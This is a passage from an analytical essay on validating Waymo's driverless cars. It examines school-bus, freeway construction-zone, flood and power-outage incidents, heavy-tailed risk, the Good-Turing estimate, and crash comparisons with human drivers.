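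The same caution applies to Waymo's figure, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Even a large fall in the rate wouldn't satisfy parents, because a driver must stop for every school bus.

The later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable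 cause.

Waymo had corrected a fault that made the software move the car on to get out of the bus's way, but that fault didn't occur in this incident. A regression test for it could have found no problem, and the car would still have passed the bus. To catch both failures, Waymo would need a test that ran until the stop arm had folded back and that included the remote agent, who was part of the system that day but doesn't appear in a replay of sensor data. Such a test would check whether the car passed the bus while children might be crossing, whatever the cause.

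### The freeways

The change in this case was a new type of road. In November 2025, Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, after years of service on city streets. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo's account of the spring is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from the November recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

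| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put extra measures in place. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes where construction is under way. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
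| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in all its driverless cars. Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents follow. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls. |

The June recall covers systems going back to March 2022, whereas the school-bus recall covers only software from 20 August 2025 until the fix. This suggests that the freeway fault didn't come from one recent update. The weakness had probably existed for years and did little harm until Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. If so, rerunning every earlier test on the latest software would have found nothing, because the software hadn't become worse. Waymo needed a better list of situations to test on freeways. Construction zones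 are among the most foreseeable conditions on American freeways, so this was also a gap in the coverage of foreseeable conditions.

#### Three rounds of fixes

Waymo corrected the problem in stages, and each time cars entered construction zones again. After the Phoenix incidents, it improved how it learned of and responded to freeway closures, which deals with work announced in advance. A month later, cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones for a different reason. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

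The June update was broader. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began letting cars back onto freeways nine days after it started installing the update, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the return to July.

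California's DMV acted after two new incidents. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, another had tried to get past Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that both incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

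It isn't clear why the problem recurred. The June update may have worked for some layouts of cones and signs and failed for others. A later release may have undone part of it, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Or the update may have made each encounter safer while the fleet met more construction zones, since Waymo added cars, cities and a large part of California over the summer. A fault in a later release would most support the strict view, whereas an update that never covered the right layouts would point to poor coverage. Waymo's public statement mentions only "unusual circumstances". Without knowing the causes, or how many construction zones the cars passed correctly, it isn't possible to say whether they had become better at handling them since May.

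Waymo evidently judged in June that the corrected cars were ready for freeways, but they were not ready for at least some of the closures they met. The amended filing lists what the update changed but not how Waymo tested it, so it is unclear how many construction zones Waymo simulated or whether it staged any on a track at 65 mph. The autumn failures are therefore evidence against these particular retests, but weaker evidence against retesting in general, because a more thorough set might have found the problem.

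#### The November recalls

Waymo has no permanent fix yet for the fault behind the closed-lane recall. For now it keeps the cars off freeways, much as it kept them off flooded roads earlier in the year. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the two recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo also stressed that nobody had been hurt in the closed-lane incidents. But this was the third restriction on freeway driving in eight months, and each time the faults first appeared on public roads, in places where people may be working on foot.

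Reports differ on how many cars the recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, including cars with the fifth and cars with the sixth generation of Waymo's system. The Machine Record, a register of incidents, notes one report that put the figure at 3,871. The June filing gives the same number and is probably the report's source. The figure of 4,488 also fits a fleet that had been growing since June.

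California will lift its order only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Until then, Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a person behind the wheel. The state has in effect adopted part of the strict view for this type of road, because Waymo's earlier approval no longer counts and the company has to supply new evidence. The state hasn't published how much evidence it wants, such as how many construction zones the cars must pass without an error. If they passed 300 in a row, chosen at random from those on California's freeways, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than one in a hundred.

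The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

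Here, as with the school buses, the car stopped correctly and then set off too soon. Waymo had known since October 2025 that its cars could fail in this way. A regression test written only for the school bus fault would not catch a car that ignored an officer's signal. A broader test would cover every case in which a car must remain stopped, including for a bus, an officer or a closed railway crossing, and would run until the reason for waiting had gone.

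## What passing the tests says about conditions nobody foresaw

A regression test repeats a situation that somebody has already thought of. The third dispute is over whether a release that passes all its tests is any more likely to cope with conditions that nobody foresaw.

Passing a test is evidence only about the tested case and sufficiently similar ones. A car that stops for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead will almost certainly stop for one 31 metres ahead. Any conclusion about less similar situations assumes that the car's behaviour *generalizes*, meaning that it carries over to situations the developer neither tested nor trained for.

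For some software, engineers can check that assumption by reading the rules. The RSS formula for following distance gives an answer at every speed, including speeds nobody has tried. A trained network has no such rule, so engineers can only find out how it behaves by running it. Experience may give them good reason to expect it to generalize, but that experience is mostly with familiar situations.

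*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) divides untested examples into two groups. Examples in the first group are so similar to known ones that the right answer follows automatically. A slightly darkened picture of a cyclist still shows a cyclist, for instance, so a developer can produce thousands of such examples by altering existing pictures. The second group contains everything else, and how to handle it is less clear, according to the paper. One suggestion is to argue that nearly every situation that matters for safety is a known example or very similar to one, so errors on the rest hardly matter. That argument would settle the dispute, but someone would have to show that it holds for city streets.

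The software may also respond differently to two situations that look alike to a person. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

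Familiar things can also combine in an unfamiliar way. If someone rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Software that passes every test with stop signs, poles and pedestrians might still confuse these two situations.

### Two worlds with one surprise per million miles

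Koopman's main argument is about how many kinds of surprise there are. He illustrated it with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop. The numbers here differ slightly from his. In both worlds, the car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles on average, and the developer drives 100 million test miles and fixes every problem that turns up.

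| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds that appear during the test | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Risk left after the fixes | Almost none | 99.9% |

In the first world, each kind of surprise turns up about ten times, and the chance that a particular kind never turns up is e^(−10), or one in 22,000. In the second, nearly every surprise is of a new kind. The developer fixes about 100 kinds out of 100,000, which removes 0.1% of the risk, and the car goes from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.001 million. Seeing half of the kinds would take 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years for a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

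Statisticians call the second pattern *heavy-tailed*. Each kind of event is too rare to show up in testing, but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that under this pattern a developer who simply drives, waits for failures and fixes them might never reach acceptable safety.

Real roads presumably produce some surprises that recur and many that don't. Nobody knows the proportions, and Koopman's slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". With such a mix, the first fixes would make the car much safer, and later ones would help less and less.

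The example also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that fixing one member of a family fixes them all. The 100 surprises in the test would then come from about 63 families, and the fixes would remove about 63% of the risk instead of 0.1%. The strength of the heavy-tail argument, like the meaning of a pass, therefore depends on how well learned software generalizes.

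Waymo's cars kept entering freeway construction zones after updates meant to prevent this, which gives some reason for pessimism. Koopman adds that retraining may fail to correct even the case it targets. He speculates that the cause is *end-to-end* learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving.

### Estimating the risk from kinds not yet seen

The two worlds produce the same number of failures during the test, so a developer can't tell them apart by counting failures alone. They differ in how many of the surprises the testers have met before, which is almost all of them in the first world and almost none in the second.

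I. J. Good's method, now called the *Good-Turing estimate*, turns this difference into a number. Take a kind of surprise that occurs at an average rate of λ per mile. After *T* test miles, the Poisson distribution gives two probabilities:

*P(not seen) = e^(−λT)*

*P(seen exactly once) = λT × e^(−λT)*

A kind that the testers haven't seen still threatens the car at its full rate of λ. On average, then, each kind adds λ × e^(−λT) to the unseen risk, which is the second probability divided by *T*. The same holds for every kind, however rare, so one can add them all up without knowing any of the rates:

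*rate of surprises of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ T*

In the first world, there are almost certainly no kinds seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero. In the second there are about 100, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 100 million, or one per million miles. This is correct, because the fixes have removed almost none of the risk.

In a mixed world, 60 of the 100 surprises might belong to a few recurring kinds, while the other 40 are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is then 0.4 per million miles, or one dangerous surprise every 2.5 million miles if all the fixes work. A count of 40 has a random error of at least six either way, so the true rate could easily be 0.3 or 0.5. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) gives the worst-case average squared error for a given number of observations and possible kinds.

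Waymo's high severity assessment already uses the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up, which at the end of a test measures the same thing as the Good-Turing estimate. For example, if five new scenarios turned up in the last ten million test miles, undiscovered ones probably still occur about once every two million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet about two of them in that time, though most might end without harm. Waymo hasn't published its own rate.

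But seeing a situation once may not be enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include situations for which a system has too few examples. If the software needs 20 examples to learn a situation reliably, a situation it has encountered only twice still counts toward the risk.

Like any mileage figure, the estimate applies only to driving similar to the test driving. It measures how often surprises occur but not how much harm they cause.

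### The flooded road in San Antonio

Two of Waymo's failures help show what "unforeseen" means in practice. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

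The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, and the filing of 6 May covered 3,791 cars. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

Waymo had foreseen floods. The simulated scenes in its February announcement of its World Model included a flooded cul-de-sac. The filing also describes the April restrictions as "additional", which implies that Waymo already had some. The car detected the water but failed to stop.

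The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads and gives no cause. Engineers may have made the software less likely to stop on such roads because an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can cause a crash. If so, they knew about both dangers but misjudged how severe one of them could be. Whatever the cause, the heavy tail isn't needed to explain this failure. Tests with deeper water on faster roads might have exposed it.

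Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. If one Waymo car misjudges a flood, every other car with the same software would probably do so too, whereas one taxi driver's mistake is little evidence of what the next driver will do. Many cars could therefore make that mistake in one night if a storm floods many roads. The shared software also let Waymo restrict all its cars within a day, which nobody could do with thousands of human drivers.

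An average failure rate does not show this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 cars gets stuck once in 1,000 days. If they get stuck independently, a recovery crew has about one car to fetch each day. If they all get stuck for the same reason, the crew may have no cars to fetch for almost three years and then 1,000 at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something a little like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its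 early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

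Service can collapse this suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 assistants each answer one request a minute. Every car gets a prompt answer at 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour.

The company hasn't published the number of requests or how many were waiting at once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the hearing revealed that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. That is about 12 cars for each assistant, even if all 70 were on duty and none were helping cars in other cities.

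Those cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo recorded as needing outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these involved dark signals, and that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them. People had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases, by SFCTA's count.

The delays also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

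Waymo told the Commission that the circumstances presented "a novel challenge". SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen, whatever people call them. Both have a point. Waymo had anticipated dark signals, since its cars had a rule for them and crossed more than 7,000 that day. A junction wasn't necessarily much harder to cross than in a small outage. The scale was new, with hundreds of cars depending on the same few people at the same time.

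Waymo could have tested one car at one dark junction 10,000 times without finding this problem, because a remote assistant would always have been free. The outage also complicates the Good-Turing estimate, which depends on what counts as one event. Waymo's cars had handled individual dark signals thousands of times, but the citywide outage was the first of its size for this fleet.

The scale was still foreseeable. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and, by SFMTA's account, spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The hotline is separate from the confirmation requests, but its failure suggested that Waymo's staff might struggle with a sudden rise in demand.

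Developers can also study such surges in advance. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu) models vehicles arriving at 1,097 highway merges to investigate how practical it would be for remote staff to supervise a fleet. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. These exercises could reveal a staff shortage that tests of individual cars would miss.

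### Stopping when unsure

Supporters of driverless cars can reply that nobody needs to foresee every condition. The car only has to detect that it can't handle a situation, stop somewhere safe and get help from a person. The company can then correct the problem in every car.

This is a good reply to the heavy-tail argument because a car can respond the same way to any kind of surprise. Suppose that in the second world the car recognizes 90% of surprises as unfamiliar and stops safely in 90% of those cases. It then handles 81% of all surprises, which cuts the rate of dangerous ones from one per million miles to one per 5.3 million. By comparison, fixing the 100 kinds of surprise that appeared in the test barely reduced the rate.

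The 90% is hard to establish. Testers can leave some situations out of the training, present them later and count how often the software recognizes them as unfamiliar. But the testers have to choose those situations, so the result applies to situations nobody foresaw only if the software recognizes them just as reliably.

Koopman considers remote help essential for robotaxis, except within very narrow operating limits, and he has no objection to it if companies do it safely. He lists four things that must go right:

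- The car has to know when to ask. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so this is far from a solved problem.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may include something that happened before the request, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
- The assistant has to be right, because the car often can't detect a wrong answer in time.

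Waymo's cars have had trouble with at least two of these conditions. During the power cut, assistants couldn't answer quickly enough. In Austin, an assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. The first condition failed in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg but did not slow the car in response.

The other part of the reply is to fix problems quickly. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a developer may have to release a car while some uncertainty about its safety remains. They think the risk might be tolerable if the car's expected safety is acceptable and the company can be trusted to reduce the uncertainty quickly using what it learns on the road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this kind of feedback,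 partly because of rare events nobody foresaw.

The feedback helps more if there are few kinds of surprise, because each correction then prevents many later failures. If there are 100,000 kinds, most corrections address something the fleet may not meet again for years, so the company would have to rely much more on the car's ability to recognize trouble.

Human drivers aren't guaranteed to cope with every surprise either, since no examiner can check how a candidate will handle a flood, a blackout and everything else that might happen over a lifetime of driving. Koopman agrees that people meet situations they have never encountered, and says they usually muddle through. They manage partly because they have a good understanding of how the world works, and partly because they sense that something is wrong and slow down to gain time. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that a driverless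 car will cope with every surprise when nobody asks it of people. But examiners can expect some of the skills a person shows in a driving test to carry over to new situations, because they know from long experience how people behave, and they have much less experience with learned software.

### Where stopping is itself dangerous

A stopped car is safe only if it has stopped in a suitable place. A car behind may hit it on a fast road. On tram or railway tracks, it may block a tram or train, or be hit by one. Stopping too late in rising water may trap its passengers.

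A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows. More than two years earlier, Koopman (2023) told Congress that robotaxis had run over fire hoses in use, dragged downed power lines along a street and stopped in the way of emergency vehicles. SFMTA is particularly concerned that stalled cars could block evacuation routes in an earthquake.

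Waymo does assess some of these dangers before it approves a release. For the impeded progress criterion, Favarò and colleagues adjust the target rates for stops and strandings to the planned size of the deployment, which was sensible in 2025. But a rate averaged over ordinary days can look excellent and still be a poor guide to the one evening when hundreds of cars stop.

Since the power cut, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

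This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it also removes a human check in conditions where Waymo once thought one was worthwhile. The 7,000 crossings in December are some evidence that the cars don't need it. If none ended in a crash, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that cars would crash in fewer than one in about 2,300 crossings in similar conditions. However, in an unknown number of the 7,000, a remote assistant had first told the car it could go.

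## What the record of driverless operation shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas, so older counts of about 200 million are out of date. The fourth dispute is whether this record resolves the doubts about testing. If the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, it may matter less that no list of tests was complete.

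Waymo announced its latest results in September and called the data "unequivocal". In late November the data on its page still ended in June, so the results don't cover the autumn's freeway incidents. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
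|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts these crashes whoever caused them.

### Which crashes Waymo counts

American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, including any in which somebody claims to be hurt. Waymo takes its crash data from these reports. For the most severe crashes it also requests the police report, and counts a serious injury if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. The total is only three serious crashes, so if late reports added three more, the 95% would fall to 90%.

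Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked. Police records of human crashes leave out vehicles in those situations too, so the exclusion is fair. But if a Waymo car makes a cyclist swerve into a van and isn't touched itself, the crash doesn't count.

For both Waymo and human drivers, the comparison counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Waymo explains this choice with an example in which two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits a human driver after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

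### Where the human rates come from

The human rates come from state police records and mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and leave out freeways, because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small to compare. The 95% figure therefore does not apply to the freeways from which California barred the cars in November.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates it compares itself with for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their citywide average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1.0 would be 64% below the citywide average and 79% below the adjusted benchmark.

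The other large adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may vary by city. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury would shrink to about 513, which is still a large benefit. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

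Some differences remain. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo uses the Poisson distribution to estimate how much of a result could be due to chance. A count of three serious crashes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected from human drivers, this is a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These ranges do not account for errors in the human benchmark.

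### Peer-reviewed studies and insurance claims

Waymo's method has been peer-reviewed. In 2024 its researchers published a comparison over 7.1 million miles and found that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. A year later, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and divided the crashes into eleven types. The cars' largest advantage over human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. They also had significantly fewer injury crashes that involved no other vehicle.

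The latest data show a similar pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers without depending on police reports. They compared liability claims, in which other people seek payment for damage or injury, with those against human drivers from matching zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The lack of injury claims over so short a distance is weak evidence, because a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles could produce the same result.

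A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the study compared Waymo with drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than older ones. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from having newer cars. Liability claims also give some indication of who was to blame, unlike crash counts. Waymo's data page lists the study as still under peer review.

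### An outside check

Both sets of studies involved Waymo. Critics want more independent evaluation, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The most thorough independent evaluation so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. This approach avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers conceal, but it requires a lot of judgement.

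Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the two rates were about the same, based on only two Waymo crashes.

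In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets where it drives most. Waymo's latest rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues. The second comparison is crude and probably too harsh on Waymo, since Waymo counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have left out.

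The IIHS study wasn't fully independent of Waymo either, because it used the company's mileage figures and the operators' own accounts of their crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with those accounts. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the operators' descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The IIHS study's human readers may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of description.

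Jang therefore relied on the contact points to study rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars rear-ended someone else about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. His data cover every company that reports to NHTSA, though most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. He compares types of crash rather than crash rates because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

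In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal data aren't good enough for monitoring a large expansion. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues think reading every crash report by hand will soon become impractical.

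### Empty cars

A robotaxi often has nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash, while a human-driven car always has a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. About 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often crashes cause injury.

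Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, and empty cars can't explain that drop. Empty cars are also a benefit to the extent that they expose fewer people to danger.

But a car that drives empty to its next passenger adds traffic. If it drives two miles for every mile with someone aboard, its injury crash rate per passenger mile is twice its rate per vehicle mile, and the 82% reduction becomes 64%. The right comparison for a taxi is with human ride-hailing drivers, who also drive without passengers between trips, but Waymo says there are no public data for this comparison.

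The kind of street may matter too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets, its crashes will tend to be less severe for reasons that have little to do with the software. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that its cars do a larger share of their driving in the dark, when driving is harder.

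### Deaths

The record is much less informative about deaths, because 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in only about three deaths at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

That figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so it isn't quite the right comparison for a single fleet. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over their 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet of human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. This benchmark is rough because it isn't adjusted for how Waymo's miles are divided among cities. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have two or fewer fatal crashes by chance about 6% of the time, so even a count that low would not show with the usual 95% confidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

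Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. It counts them among serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate figure.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a self-driving car in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Fatal crashes since then include one in September 2025. According to the incident report, cited in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, an article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by a passing car, whose driver fled. Being hit from behind doesn't automatically clear the Waymo car, because a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit. Jang looked for signs of this problem in rear-end crashes generally and didn't find any.

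A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also causes fewer deaths. It is hard to say how many fewer, because three serious crashes are too few to estimate how often this fleet's crashes are fatal.

### Five cities and many releases

Waymo is open to the public in more than ten cities, but the comparison covers only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says it includes a city once it has driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the newest cities, where the company has the least experience. San Antonio, where the flood swept a car away, is among the cities left out.

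Even in the five cities, some results are based on too few expected crashes to be conclusive. Atlanta's reduction in serious crashes is listed as 100%, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so Waymo's cars would have had a 15% chance of having none even if they were no safer. The injury results are stronger, with a reduction of at least 65% in each city. In the company's June announcement (Waymo, 2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said that this consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

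Waymo also combines the miles from every software release since driverless service began. Under a strict standard that judges each release only on its own miles, the total isn't evidence about any car now on the road. Waymo replies that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes to analyse.

Waymo's cumulative totals allow a partial check on whether the older miles obscure a decline in the newer software. The reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million, while the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives the results for the most recent quarter. In those three months the cars had roughly 28 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 162, a reduction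 of about 83%. The total for serious crashes didn't rise, whereas human drivers would have been expected to have about eight, though some police reports may have been missing. These results are good evidence against a general decline in the newer software.

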